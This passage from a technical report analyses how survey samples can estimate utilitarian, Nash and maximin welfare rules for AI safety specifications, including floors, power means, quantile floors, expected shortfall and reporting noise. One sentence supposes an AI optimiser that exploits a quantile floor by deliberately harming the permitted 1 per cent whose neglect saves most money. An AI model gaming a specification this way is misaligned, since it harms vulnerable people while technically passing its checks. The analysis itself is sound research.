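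However, these failures come from very high incomes. In some of the simulations the logarithm of income followed a normal distribution, which makes $L$ easy to estimate, and the failures came from the arithmetic mean. Gains capped at 1 do not have this problem. The theoretical result about low incomes, unlike the poor coverage, applies directly to the Nash rule. The bootstrap would still protect poorly against near-zero gains, because it can only resample people in the survey.

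*Income distribution and inequality measurement* (Cowell and Flachaire, 2007) found that fitting a statistical model to the upper tail of incomes can greatly improve estimates of inequality. An agency could fit one to the lower tail of gains, but the result would then depend on the shape it assumed for the distribution where the sample has the fewest people.

Poverty indices can be estimated much more reliably. A typical index scores each person below a poverty line by how far below it they are, up to a maximum of 1 for someone with no income. If the line is fixed, this limits how much one person can affect the estimate. In the same simulations, the 95 per cent intervals for one such index contained the true value 93 to 96 per cent of the time. The cap on what one person can contribute seems to be the important feature, and most proposed repairs to the Nash rule introduce some kind of cap.

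### Putting a floor under gains

The simplest repair is to count every gain below some floor $c$ as if it were $c$. The logarithms then lie between $\ln c$ and 0, so Hoeffding's bound applies again, with the sample size multiplied by the square of the range:

$$n \ge \left(\ln\frac1c\right)^2\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The table gives the sample size that guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, an estimate of the floored $L$ to within 0.05, or of the geometric mean to within about 5 per cent. It also shows which policy ranks higher if the unlucky 1 per cent really gain 0.00001.

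| Floor | Sufficient sample | Higher-ranked policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,912 | A |
| 0.01 | 15,647 | A |
| 0.001 | 35,205 | A |
| 0.00001 | 97,791 | B |

Any floor above about 0.0001 makes A the winner in this example, however little the unlucky people get. The floor therefore changes the rule as well as stabilising the estimate, and in close cases it determines the winner.

An agency can at least make that choice visible by stating the floor as an exchange rate. Moving one person from 0.55 to a floor of 0.01 lowers the sum of logarithms by about 4.0, and moving one person from 0.55 to 0.60 raises it by 0.087. One person dropping to the floor therefore outweighs the improvement for up to 46 others. With a floor of 0.00001, one person outweighs up to 125 others. Under the utilitarian rule, a person who drops to 0.01 outweighs the same improvement for only about ten others. People may disagree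 about the right exchange rate, but they can discuss it more easily than the fifth decimal place of a gain.

This kind of floor also differs from a requirement that everybody receive at least $c$, because it changes how the agency scores people with low gains but doesn't guarantee them anything. Once somebody's gain is below the floor, a policy that reduces it further doesn't change the score.

### Adding a constant before taking logarithms

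Another common repair is to average $\ln(c + g)$ for some positive constant $c$. This is defined at zero and, if $c$ is small, barely changes the score of anybody with a moderate gain. But as $c$ grows, the rule turns into the utilitarian one. Expanding the logarithm shows why:

$$\ln(c+g) = \ln c + \frac gc - \frac{g^2}{2c^2} + \cdots$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second, averaged over the population, is the mean gain divided by $c$. The remaining terms total at most $1/(2c^2)$ in absolute value, so they are too small to matter when $c$ is large. If two policies have mean gains that differ by $\Delta$, any $c$ above $1/(2\Delta)$ guarantees the same ranking as the utilitarian rule. Cousins gives the same limit for a family of welfare functions that includes the Nash rule.

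The change is gradual. If the people whom A treats badly get 0.01, the share of them at which B overtakes A rises with the constant:

| Constant added | Share at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| 0 (Nash rule) | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 8.3% |
| No limit (utilitarian rule) | 8.5% |

Adding $c$ to everyone's gain is the same as lowering everyone's disagreement point by $c$. With a constant of 1, the agency measures gains from a fictional outcome that is as far below the real disagreement point as the best outcome is above it. The rule otherwise needs no comparisons between people, but adding a constant or a floor makes them necessary. Either repair works only if a gain of, say, 0.01 means the same for everybody.

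Making the constant tiny does not avoid the problem. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, study economists' habit of using $\ln(1+Y)$ or similar functions to estimate a treatment's percentage effect on an outcome $Y$, such as earnings, that can be zero. They prove that if the treatment changes the share of people at zero, changing the constant can make the estimated effect any size. Choosing the constant is equivalent to choosing the units. Multiplying the outcome by a large factor $a$ shifts the estimated effect by roughly $\ln a$ times the change in the share of people above zero.

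They tested this on ten papers in the *American Economic Review* that had used a closely related function and published their data. Converting the outcome from dollars to cents, or making an equivalent change of units, changed the estimated effect by more than 100 per cent in five of the ten, including one where it rose from 0.003 to 0.017. In the three papers whose estimates changed by less than 10 per cent, the treatment had almost no effect on the share of people at zero.

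When the agency compares two policies, the constant can change which one ranks higher as well as the size of the gap. Suppose the unlucky 1 per cent get exactly nothing under A. With a constant of 0.01, A leads B by 0.044 in the average logarithm. With 0.0001 the two tie, and with 0.000001 B leads by 0.046. Dividing a small constant by ten lowers A's average by about 0.023, which is 1 per cent of $\ln 10$, as the formula implies.

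If researchers want to give extra weight to people with little, Chen and Roth recommend that they state directly how much a move away from zero is worth. The exchange rate for a floor is one way to do this. Chen and Roth also suggest estimating separate effects for people who move to or from zero and for everybody else. An agency could report the share of people with no gain alongside the mean logarithm of the others' gains. To rank policies, it would still have to say how to trade one figure off against the other.

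Chen and Roth also prove that, when outcomes can be zero, no measure of a treatment's effect can have all three of these properties: it averages effects over individuals, it does not depend on the units, and it can be computed without knowing how each individual would fare both with and without the treatment. Medical trials usually lack this knowledge because each patient either gets the drug or does not, but a survey that asks the same people about both policies provides it.

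So the agency could instead take the ratio between each person's gains under A and B, cap it at, say, a factor of 100 in either direction, and average the logarithms, counting a person as zero if both gains are zero. The cap limits each person's influence, and doubling one person's gains under both policies still changes nothing. But the resulting comparisons can form a cycle. If three people rank three policies in rotating order and every ratio exceeds the cap, the method reduces to majority voting, and each policy loses to one of the others.

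### Trimming the sample

Trimming means discarding a fixed share of the most extreme observations. Cowell and Flachaire describe it as protection against outliers, which may seriously bias both an estimate and its apparent precision. Trimming makes sense if the lowest figures are probably mistakes, but a gain near zero could also be correct, for example for someone whose ventilator loses power.

In the running example, an agency that drops the lowest 1 per cent of gains from a sample of 1,000 removes ten people. If the sample includes at least ten of the unlucky people, everyone removed will be unlucky. When the unlucky gain 0.00001, B is the right choice, but the agency chooses A 22 per cent of the time with the untrimmed sample and about 99 per cent of the time with the trimmed one. Even if the agency surveyed the entire population, trimming would make A seem to give everybody 0.60. Trimming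 makes the estimate more stable by leaving out the people on whom the Nash ranking depends, so it is a poor choice for a safety specification unless the agency can check that the discarded answers are errors.

### Power means between Nash and utilitarian

A power mean raises each gain to a power $p$, averages, and then reverses the power:

$$M_p = \left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

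The power mean of the gains equals their ordinary mean at $p=1$, approaches their geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and approaches the lowest gain as $p$ approaches $-\infty$. Cousins shows that power means are the only welfare functions that satisfy a standard set of axioms plus two about units and scale. Adding an axiom that favours transfers from the better-off to the worse-off restricts $p$ to 1 or less.

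When $p$ lies between 0 and 1, $g^p$ also lies between 0 and 1, even for somebody who gains nothing. One person can therefore shift the average of $g^p$ by at most $1/n$. Applying the delta method to the last step, and assuming the least favourable distribution of gains, gives a variance of at most about

$$\text{Var}(\hat M_p) \lesssim \frac{1}{2pn}\left(1-\frac p2\right)^{2/p-1}$$

For small $p$ this is close to $0.18/(pn)$, so the required sample grows without limit as the rule approaches Nash. The next table shows roughly how many people the agency needs to sample, in the worst case, for an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. It also includes results from a repeated test in which the badly treated people get 0.01.

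| Power $p$ | Approximate worst-case sample | Share at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian rule) | 390 | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 650 | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 1,200 | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 2,900 | 2.6% |
| 0 (Nash rule) | nearly everyone | 2.1% |

These figures rely on a normal approximation, so a formal guarantee would need more people. A power of 0.1 behaves much like the Nash rule in this test and has a manageable worst case. Of the repairs considered here, it may be the best for an agency that wants something close to the Nash rule and is willing to compare gains between people.

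It still departs from the Nash rule when gains are tiny. With 1 per cent of people badly treated and $p = 0.1$, B ranks higher only if those people gain less than about a billionth. At any power above about 0.12, A ranks higher even if they gain nothing.

Close comparisons also remain hard. If $p$ is 0.1 and the unlucky people gain 0.00001, A is the right choice, but B comes out ahead in about 21 per cent of samples of 1,000. Cousins also points out that for $p$ from 0 up to but not including 1, the slope of the power mean is unbounded near zero. A small error in measuring a very low gain can then have a disproportionate effect, although for positive $p$ one person's total effect is limited.

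The agency would still have to choose $p$. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proposes inferring it from a policy maker's past decisions. If everyone's weight in the welfare function is known, the number of past comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected. But the method requires the utility of every affected person under each option, which the agency does not have for a population of ten million. It also assumes that no utility falls below a positive minimum.

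## The maximin rule: why a sample cannot find the worst-off person

The repairs to the Nash rule all limited how much one person can change a policy's score. No such limit is possible under the maximin rule, because the score is the worst-off person's gain. To estimate it, an agency has to find that person or someone whose gain is equally low. The parties are again individuals, and we still assume that the survey can reach everyone and that people report their gains exactly.

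### The chance of missing a small group

Suppose a policy treats a share $q$ of the population badly. One random draw misses all of them with probability $1-q$, so $n$ independent draws miss them with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives the sample that includes at least one of them with probability $1-\delta$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{q}$$

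For 95 per cent confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is almost exactly 3, so the agency needs about $3/q$ people. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In the running example $q$ is 1 per cent, so a sample of 300 people includes at least one of the unlucky people about 95 per cent of the time. The lowest gain under A in such a sample is $g$, which is less than the 0.55 that B gives everybody, so the agency picks B, the right maximin choice. If the sample misses the unlucky people, the lowest gain under A is 0.60 and the agency wrongly picks A. These odds are the same whether the unlucky people get 0.01 or 0.00001, whereas the Nash rule needs a sample of around 6,000 to be equally reliable in the second case.

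Medical researchers mostly use the rule in the other direction. If none of $n$ patients suffers a side effect, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that it affects fewer than $3/n$ of all patients. *Reactogenicity of an Inactivated, Split-Virion Quadrivalent Influenza Vaccine in Infants and Children*, a flu-vaccine trial, calculated at the planning stage that 300 children would give a 95.1 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects one child in 100, but only a 63.3 per cent chance for a reaction that affects one in 300. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that a trial with no cases does not show that there is no risk.

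The required sample grows quickly as the badly treated group shrinks. The table assumes a population of ten million, with each person interviewed at most once.

| People badly treated | Sample for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 299 |
| 10,000 | 2,994 |
| 1,000 | about 29,900 |
| 100 | about 295,000 |
| 10 | about 2.6 million |
| 1 | 9.5 million |

The last row is exact. A sample of $n$ people out of $N$ includes any particular person with probability $n/N$, so a 95 per cent chance of including that person requires sampling 95 per cent of the population. The required sample therefore grows in proportion to the population, whereas population size hardly mattered for the utilitarian rule.

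### An impossibility argument

A cleverer method than looking for the lowest gain in the sample would not help. The argument has four premises.

1. The agency learns a person's gain only by interviewing that person. Beforehand, it knows only that gains lie between 0 and 1.
2. Whatever the true population is, the agency therefore cannot rule out another that is identical except that one person gains nothing.
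3. A sample that leaves this person out is the same in both populations.
4. A guarantee with confidence $1-\delta$ has to hold in every population that the agency cannot rule out. If somebody gains nothing, the agency may claim that everyone gains something in at most a share $\delta$ of samples.

Now suppose that everybody gains 0.55, and that the agency's method correctly reports some positive minimum in a share $p$ of samples. Choose one person at random and reduce their gain to zero. Any given sample leaves that person out with probability $1-n/N$, and the method then reports the same positive minimum as before, which is now false. Averaged over the possible choices of person, the method makes this mistake with probability at least $p(1-n/N)$, so for at least one of them it does so that often. The fourth premise limits this to $\delta$, which gives

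$$p \le \frac{\delta}{1-n/N}$$

With a sample of one million out of ten million and 95 per cent confidence, $p$ is at most 5.6 per cent. The upper limit rises to 10 per cent with a sample of five million and reaches 100 per cent only at 9.5 million. An agency that interviewed nobody and announced a positive minimum at random 5 per cent of the time would do nearly as well as one that surveyed a million people.

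So without assumptions about the people at the bottom, no sample well short of a census can show that the lowest gain is above zero. A Bayesian analysis could report a positive minimum from a smaller sample, but only if its prior already gives a low probability to gains near zero. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about counts of zero. Reports of no burglary from 99 per cent of a city's residents are much better evidence that there were none than the same reports from only 10 per cent.

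A sample can show that a policy treats someone badly, but not that it treats nobody badly. A single interview with somebody who gains 0.01 proves that the minimum is no higher than 0.01. To rank B above A, the agency needs an upper limit on A's minimum, which a survey can provide, and a lower limit on B's, which must come from another source. For example, if B's design guarantees each household a certain supply of electricity, engineers can check the design without asking the households.

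### What the lowest gain in a sample measures

The lowest gain in a sample does estimate something, but it is not the population minimum. More than a share $t$ of the population lies below it only if all $n$ draws avoid the bottom $t$, which has probability $(1-t)^n$. The average share below it is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^n\,dt = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

as long as no two people have exactly the same gain. Roughly speaking, the sample minimum estimates the gain that a share $1/(n+1)$ of people fall below. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average value is exactly $1/(n+1)$, which mirrors the standard result for the maximum that Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, use to explain why the most extreme observation is too optimistic a limit. In a population of ten million, a survey of 1,000 people leaves about 10,000 others, on average, who do worse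 than anyone it found.

The quantity being estimated also changes with the sample size. Interviewing more people can lower the sample minimum but never raise it, so policies look worse the more closely the agency examines them. Suppose gains are distributed identically under two policies, and the agency asks 10,000 people about one and 1,000 other people about the other. The lowest of the 11,000 gains is equally likely to come from any interview, so the first policy looks worse 91 per cent of the time. A comparison of sample minimums is fair only if both samples are the same size, and even then it compares low quantiles instead of minimums. (The scenario approach in control engineering uses the same reasoning to limit the share of cases in which a design fails.)

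Errors in the answers cause further trouble, since the lowest answer may come from the person who made the largest mistake.

### Extrapolating below the sample

Statisticians who work on extreme value theory reject the second premise of the impossibility argument. They assume that the distribution has a regular shape near its end, so that the lowest gains in the sample indicate how much lower gains can go. More exactly, they assume that the minimum of a sample, suitably rescaled, settles into a limiting distribution as the sample grows. It then follows that, below a low enough threshold $u$, people's distance from the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution. Because gains have a lower limit, this usually takes the form

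$$\Pr(u - g > y \mid g < u) \approx \left(1-\frac{s\,y}{\beta}\right)^{1/s}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $s>0$ the shape. The probability reaches zero at $y=\beta/s$, so the lowest possible gain is $u-\beta/s$.

To use this, an agency chooses a threshold with the $k$ lowest gains below it, fits $\beta$ and $s$ to those gains, and calculates the endpoint. Suppose it surveys 10,000 people and uses the lowest 100, following the rule of thumb of Gruffaz and colleagues that $k$ should be about $\sqrt n$. If the threshold is 0.30 and the fit gives $\beta=0.05$ and $s=0.2$, the estimated endpoint is 0.05. The lowest gain in such a sample would typically be about 0.15, so the agency would be extrapolating about 0.10 below anything it has observed. The usual large-sample formula for a maximum-likelihood fit gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.08, so the data are compatible with an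 endpoint of zero even if the assumed shape is right.

Estimating $s$ is a large part of the difficulty, and Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2014), in *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, avoid it. They work with upper limits, and apply their method to the ages of women who lived past 110. For gains, with $g_{(j)}$ as the $j$-th lowest in the sample, the mirror image of their estimator is

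$$g_{(1)}-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}a_i\left(g_{(k+1+i)}-g_{(k+1)}\right),\qquad a_i=\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{k+i}\right)$$

The weights $a_i$ add up to 1, so the estimator takes the lowest gain in the sample and subtracts a weighted average of the spacings between low gains. It converges to the true endpoint if the regularity assumption holds, $k$ grows without limit, and $k/n$ shrinks to zero. But convergence can be very slow when $s$ is close to zero. If $k$ is too small, the estimate varies a lot between samples, and if $k$ is too large, it is biased. For $s$ below one half, which Fraga Alves and colleagues regard as the most common case in practice, the error does not follow a normal distribution even in large samples, so the usual confidence intervals do not apply.

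It would be hard to base a formal guarantee on either method, because the assumption is about people the survey did not interview, and the sample can test it only indirectly. The assumption fails for policy A, under which everyone has one of two gains. If a sample from A contains none of the unlucky people, all the spacings are zero and the estimated endpoint is 0.60. A real population might have a smooth distribution of gains down to 0.2 and also contain one person whose ventilator has a faulty backup battery. That person's gain is unrelated to the shape of the distribution above it.

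Gruffaz and colleagues show how much a guarantee of this kind has to assume. They want a classifier, such as one for cancer screening, that misses positive cases at a rate far below one in $n$, where $n$ is the number of positive cases in its training data. Without assumptions about the tail, the confidence available for a rate $\alpha$ that small is only about $n\alpha$. For one person in ten million and a sample of 1,000, that is 0.01 per cent. They prove a useful guarantee only by assuming that the generalised Pareto approximation improves quickly further into the tail. This is false for some common distributions, including the log-normal, and they describe their analysis as an optimistic scenario. Their guarantee also limits only the share of cases beyond a threshold, which is less than the maximin rule requires.

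### An attempt to measure the world's lowest living standard

Development economists have tried to estimate a minimum from real data. In *Are the world's poorest being left behind?*, Ravallion (2016) asked whether the lowest level of consumption in the developing world had risen since 1981. He used more than 900 household surveys from 125 countries, the most recent of which covered 2.1 million households, but he still did not regard the lowest recorded consumption as a credible estimate. Surveys typically ask about food over the previous week or two, so the lowest figure may reflect a bad fortnight or a mistake.

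He assumed instead that nobody recorded above a cut-off could be living at the true minimum, and that people recorded further below the cut-off were more likely to be living there. His estimate is the average consumption of people below the cut-off, with each person weighted by their distance from it. With a cut-off of $1.25 a day, the estimated minimum averaged $0.67 over the three decades. A cut-off of $1.00 gave $0.55, and a cut-off of $2.00, which he thought implausibly high, gave $0.90. He named the cut-off as the main source of statistical imprecision.

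The estimated trend also depends on the cut-off. Between 1981 and 2011 the estimated minimum rose from $0.59 to $0.68 with the higher of the two main cut-offs, but only from $0.52 to $0.53 with the lower one. Average consumption nearly doubled over the same period, so his conclusion that the poorest had gained little holds with either cut-off. But if an agency had to choose between two policies with similar minimums, the cut-off could determine which one looked better.

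Ravallion's estimate of $0.67 is also less of a minimum than its name suggests. In 2011, 3.7 per cent of people in the developing world had recorded consumption below it. He attributes this to temporary shortfalls, which is plausible for consumption. But even if the records were exact, as we assume for gains, his method would average over many poor people, and the very poorest would barely affect the result. It is therefore closer to the substitutes below than to the maximin rule.

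### Quantile floors

A quantile floor requires that all but a stated small share of people get at least a stated gain. If the share is $\alpha$ and the gain is $c$, a policy passes when

$$\Pr(g < c) \le \alpha$$

For example, a rule could allow at most 1 per cent of people to gain less than 0.5. The simplest rule in ASPAI's related work passes an option if 90 per cent of people accept it. It has the same form, except that each person decides what is acceptable to them.

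The agency can test a quantile floor by counting. If it interviews about $3/\alpha$ people and finds nobody below $c$, the policy passes with 95 per cent confidence. This test needs few interviews, but it often rejects policies that meet the requirement. With $\alpha$ at 1 per cent and a sample of 299, a policy that leaves only 0.5 per cent of people below the floor passes just 22 per cent of the time. To pass such a policy 95 per cent of the time, and still reject 95 per cent of the time when the true share is 1 per cent, the agency needs about 3,140 people and can allow up to 22 of them below the floor. Both sample sizes grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and neither depends much on the size of the population.

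An agency could instead fix the share and estimate the gain at that point, known as the $\alpha$-quantile, $Q_\alpha$. This can be much harder. The standard error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{f(Q_\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

where $f(Q_\alpha)$ is the density of people around the quantile. If few people have gains near it, small changes in the sample move the estimate a long way. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, give one bound for quantile estimates that depends on this density and another that does not. Policy A is an extreme case, because exactly 1 per cent of people get $g$ and the next person up gets 0.60. The estimated 1 per cent quantile is $g$ in about half of all samples and 0.60 in the other half, and interviewing more people does not help until the sample is nearly a census. With errors in the answers,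 quantile estimates generally converge more slowly still, as Hall and Lahiri (2008), in *Estimation of Distributions, Moments and Quantiles in Deconvolution Problems*, show.

For a formal specification it therefore seems better to fix the gain and test the share.

### The mean gain of the worst-off share

Expected shortfall is the average gain of the worst-off share $\alpha$ of the population. Financial analysts, who apply it to losses, also call it conditional value at risk. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, define it for losses, and substituting $1-g$ for the loss gives

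$$\text{ES}_\alpha = \max_{\mu}\left\{\mu-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(\mu-g,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The maximum occurs where $\mu$ is the $\alpha$-quantile. The formula then equals the quantile minus the average distance by which the gains of the worst-off share fall below it. The standard estimate applies the same formula to the sample, which amounts to averaging the lowest $\alpha n$ gains.

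At $\alpha=1$, expected shortfall is the mean gain, and the rule is utilitarian. At $\alpha=1/N$, it is the gain of the single worst-off person, and the rule is maximin. An agency can therefore choose how much of the population to protect in this way, and the required sample grows as the protected share shrinks. Only about $\alpha n$ of the people interviewed contribute to the average, so the standard error is approximately

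$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)(Q_\alpha-\text{ES}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n}}$$

where $\sigma_\alpha^2$ is the variance of gains within the worst-off share. The second term in the numerator arises because the sample may contain too many or too few people from that share.

A specification needs protection mainly against estimates that are too high. For gains between 0 and 1 and a reasonably large sample, the bound of Mhammedi and colleagues implies that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the estimate exceeds the truth by at most

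$$2.26\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha n}}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3\alpha n}$$

This assumes the least favourable case, in which the worst-off gain nothing. The bound is tighter if they gain something. The next table compares the sample sizes needed for quantile floors and expected shortfall at 95 per cent confidence, ignoring the finite population correction.

| Share $\alpha$ | Quantile floor, nobody below it | Quantile floor, true share half of $\alpha$ | Expected shortfall within 0.05, normal approximation | Expected shortfall within 0.05, proven bound |
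|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 630 | 22,000 | 151,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,140 | 108,000 | 756,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 31,400 | 1.1 million | 7.6 million |

Estimating expected shortfall takes a large sample because the agency has to estimate how badly people do as well as how many do badly. But the estimate doesn't jump when the sample changes slightly. If a sample of 10,000 under A includes 90 unlucky people instead of 100, and each gets 0.01, the estimated shortfall for the worst-off 1 per cent rises from 0.01 to 0.069, while the estimated quantile jumps from 0.01 to 0.60. A sample of 300 is enough to rank A and B correctly 95 per cent of the time, because B's shortfall of 0.55 is so much higher.

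Another substitute is the minimum over groups, the lowest of the group averages $\bar g_k$. It requires choosing the groups in advance, whereas expected shortfall is calculated from whoever does worst under each policy, and those people may differ between policies.

### Who stops counting

The number of people A can leave with a gain of 0.01 before the agency prefers B depends on the rule. Under the maximin rule, one such person is enough for the agency to prefer B. If the agency compares the expected shortfall of the worst-off 1 per cent, A can leave about 8,500 people out of ten million with that gain. If it requires that at most 1 per cent gain less than 0.5, A passes until the number exceeds 100,000.

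Further losses to people already below a quantile floor don't affect the result, as with the floor under gains in the Nash rule. Nor does helping them, unless the help lifts them over the floor. Ravallion criticises the most common poverty measure, the share of people below a poverty line, for the same reason, since it attaches no value to raising the lowest living standard. This weakness is serious when an AI system does the optimising. If hurting a few people makes a policy cheaper, the system has an incentive to use up the whole permitted 1 per cent and to choose the people whose neglect saves the most money.

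Expected shortfall averages over everybody in the worst-off share, so it treats two people who gain 0.01 each the same as two who gain 0 and 0.02. If one person in ten million drops from 0.55 to 0, the expected shortfall of the worst-off 1 per cent falls by at most 0.0000055, which no survey could detect. A supporter of the maximin rule might object that this person's complaint is as strong as it would be if 100,000 others shared it.

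The philosopher John Rawls, whose work inspired much of the interest in maximin, may not have meant to focus on the single worst-off person. He argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged, but according to Ravallion he recognised that identifying the poorest person is too demanding. Rawls had in mind representative members of the least advantaged group, and expected shortfall is arguably closer to this than a single individual's gain is.

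For a safety specification, expected shortfall seems the better substitute if the agency can afford the interviews, and a quantile floor with a very small $\alpha$ is a reasonable second choice. A smaller $\alpha$ requires more interviews. To show that fewer than 100 people in ten million fall below a floor, the agency would have to interview about 295,000 people and find none below it.

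## Noise in what people report

So far the agency has known the exact gain of everyone it interviewed. Real answers contain elicitation noise. Suppose person $i$ reports

$$r_i = g_i + e_i$$

where the error $e_i$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of $s = 0.1$. It is independent of the person's gain and of everybody else's error. Someone who gains 0.55 then reports between about 0.35 and 0.75 in 95 per cent of interviews. The survey can still reach everyone.

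### Additive errors under the three rules

Under the utilitarian rule, the errors average out. The mean report is an unbiased estimate of the mean gain, and its variance is $(\sigma^2+s^2)/n$. Reliability is the share of the variance in reports that comes from real differences between people:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}$$

The agency therefore needs $1/R$ times as many people as it would with exact answers. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliability is 0.89 and the sample grows by 12 per cent. Under policy A, where most people gain the same, reliability is only 0.26 and the sample nearly quadruples, but only from 36 people to 136 for a standard error of 0.01. Under policy B everybody gains the same, so reliability is zero, but a hundred reports give the mean a standard error of 0.01.

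Comparing A and B also remains easy. If 100 people report on both policies with independent errors, the chance of wrongly preferring B is about 0.3 per cent, up from under one in a million without errors.

The logarithm curves downwards, so an error that lowers a report takes more off its logarithm than an equal error upwards adds. For gains well above $s$,

$$\mathbb E[\ln(g+e)] \approx \ln g - \frac{s^2}{2g^2}$$

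The bias is about −0.014 at a gain of 0.60 and −0.125 at a gain of 0.2. Interviewing more people does not reduce it. An agency that knows $s$ could correct for it, but only for people whose gains are well above zero. When gains are close to zero, many reports are zero or negative and have no logarithm. Someone who gains 0.00001 gives such a report half the time. If the unlucky 1 per cent gain that little under A, 99 per cent of samples of 1,000 contain at least one such report.

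With exact answers, a floor of 0.00001 made the Nash rule correctly choose B in this case. With noisy answers, half of the unlucky people's reports are at the floor, but the other half are positive and typically several hundredths. The average logarithm of their reports is about −7.2, which corresponds to a gain of 0.0007, about 70 times the true gain. The rule now wrongly chooses A in about 99 per cent of samples of 10,000, and a larger sample only makes the agency more confident in that choice. Discarding the zero and negative reports would increase A's lead.

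If a questionnaire didn't allow answers below zero, people who gain nothing could err only upwards. If it recorded every negative answer as zero, their average report would be 0.04. This would hardly change the estimated mean gain of the population, but it would make the people whom the Nash and maximin rules are meant to protect appear to gain something.

The maximin rule depends on the lowest report, which reflects large negative errors as well as low gains. The lowest of a million independent normal errors is on average about 4.9 standard deviations below zero. The next table shows the average estimates for policy B, where everyone's true gain is 0.55.

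| Number of reports | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 1 million | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 10 million | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

With a million reports, B appears to leave somebody with almost nothing, and a full census would make it look even worse. The lowest report also rarely comes from the person who gains least. If one of the million really gained only 0.2, that person would give the lowest report only about one time in ten.

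B still ranks above A, because the lowest report under A is even lower. But the ranking can fail if people report more accurately on one policy than another. Suppose a third policy gives everybody 0.45, and people know it well enough to halve the standard deviation of their errors. In a sample of 10,000, its lowest report would average about 0.26, compared with 0.16 for B, so the agency would choose the third policy even though it is worse.

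Noise also distorts the substitutes for maximin. If a specification allows at most 1 per cent of people to gain less than 0.5, B passes easily, but 31 per cent of reports under B fall below 0.5. The average of the lowest 1 per cent of reports is about 0.28 instead of 0.55. That average converges as the sample grows, whereas the lowest report keeps falling.

### Errors in proportion to the gain

The results depend on the form of the noise. Suppose instead that people misjudge their gains by a factor:

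$$r_i = g_i\,e^{\eta_i}$$

where $\eta_i$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $t$. Taking logarithms gives $\ln r_i = \ln g_i + \eta_i$, so the mean logarithm of the reports is an unbiased estimate of $L$. The mean report is now biased upwards, by a factor of $e^{t^2/2}$.

If $t$ is 0.5, someone who gains 0.00001 reports between about 0.000004 and 0.000027 95 per cent of the time. The agency can easily distinguish this person from someone who gains 0.001. If the errors for the two policies are independent, comparing A and B under the Nash rule takes only about 40 per cent more people than it would with exact answers.

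The utilitarian rule does worse. The mean gain under B appears to be 0.62 instead of 0.55. This would not matter if the same factor applied to A, but suppose people know A better and $t$ is only 0.2 for A. A's mean gain then appears to be about 0.61, and B wrongly ranks above A however many people the agency interviews. The maximin rule remains unreliable, since the lowest of a million reports under B would be about 0.05.

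For a safety specification, the additive model seems more accurate for gains near zero. Answers on a scale from 0 to 100 are unlikely to become a hundred times more precise when gains become a hundred times smaller. Errors proportional to the gain are more plausible when people state amounts of money or ratios, but probably only over a limited range. An agency that uses the multiplicative model to justify the Nash rule assumes that people report very small gains very accurately, though it has the least evidence for gains of that size.

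### Errors in a person's unit or disagreement point

Some errors are the same for every policy. Suppose person $i$ reports $a_i g_i(x)$ for each policy $x$, where the constant $a_i$ is that person's scale error. The Nash ranking stays the same because it does not depend on anyone's scale. Under the utilitarian rule, the error gives each person a weight of $a_i$. If the badly treated 1 per cent gain 0.01 under A and report everything on a scale more than about nine times too large, the utilitarian ranking switches from favouring A to favouring B.

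One person's error of scale can change which option the maximin rule picks. Suppose somebody who gains 0.60 under A and 0.55 under B reports 0.006 and 0.0055, a hundredth of the true values. Both reports are lower than the 0.01 that the badly treated people get under A. The rule now picks A, because the person who appears worst off slightly prefers it. If everybody made the same error of scale, no rule's ranking would change.

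If the agency sets the disagreement point $d_i$ too high by $h_i$, it records a gain of $g_i(x)-h_i$ under every policy. This leaves the utilitarian ranking unchanged. The maximin score changes by no more than the largest such error, which can still reverse a close ranking.

An error in the disagreement point affects the Nash rule most when a person's gain is near zero. If the disagreement point is 0.005 too high, a person who gains 0.01 under A appears to gain half as much, and the difference between the logarithms of their gains under A and B changes by 0.68. For someone who gains 0.60 under A, the same error changes the difference by only 0.0008. An error of 0.01 or more would eliminate the first person's recorded gain under A.

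Errors of this kind may be common in specifications for AI systems. If the disagreement point is a world where nobody deploys the system, people must guess how they would fare there, and many may guess wrong in the same direction. Suppose the 100,000 gain 0.00001 under A, so that B is the right Nash choice. If they all set their disagreement point 0.001 too low, the Nash choice becomes A.

### Asking more people or asking again

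If random errors are the main problem, the agency can put the question to the same people repeatedly and average their answers. With $m$ independent answers from each of $n$ people, the variance of the mean is

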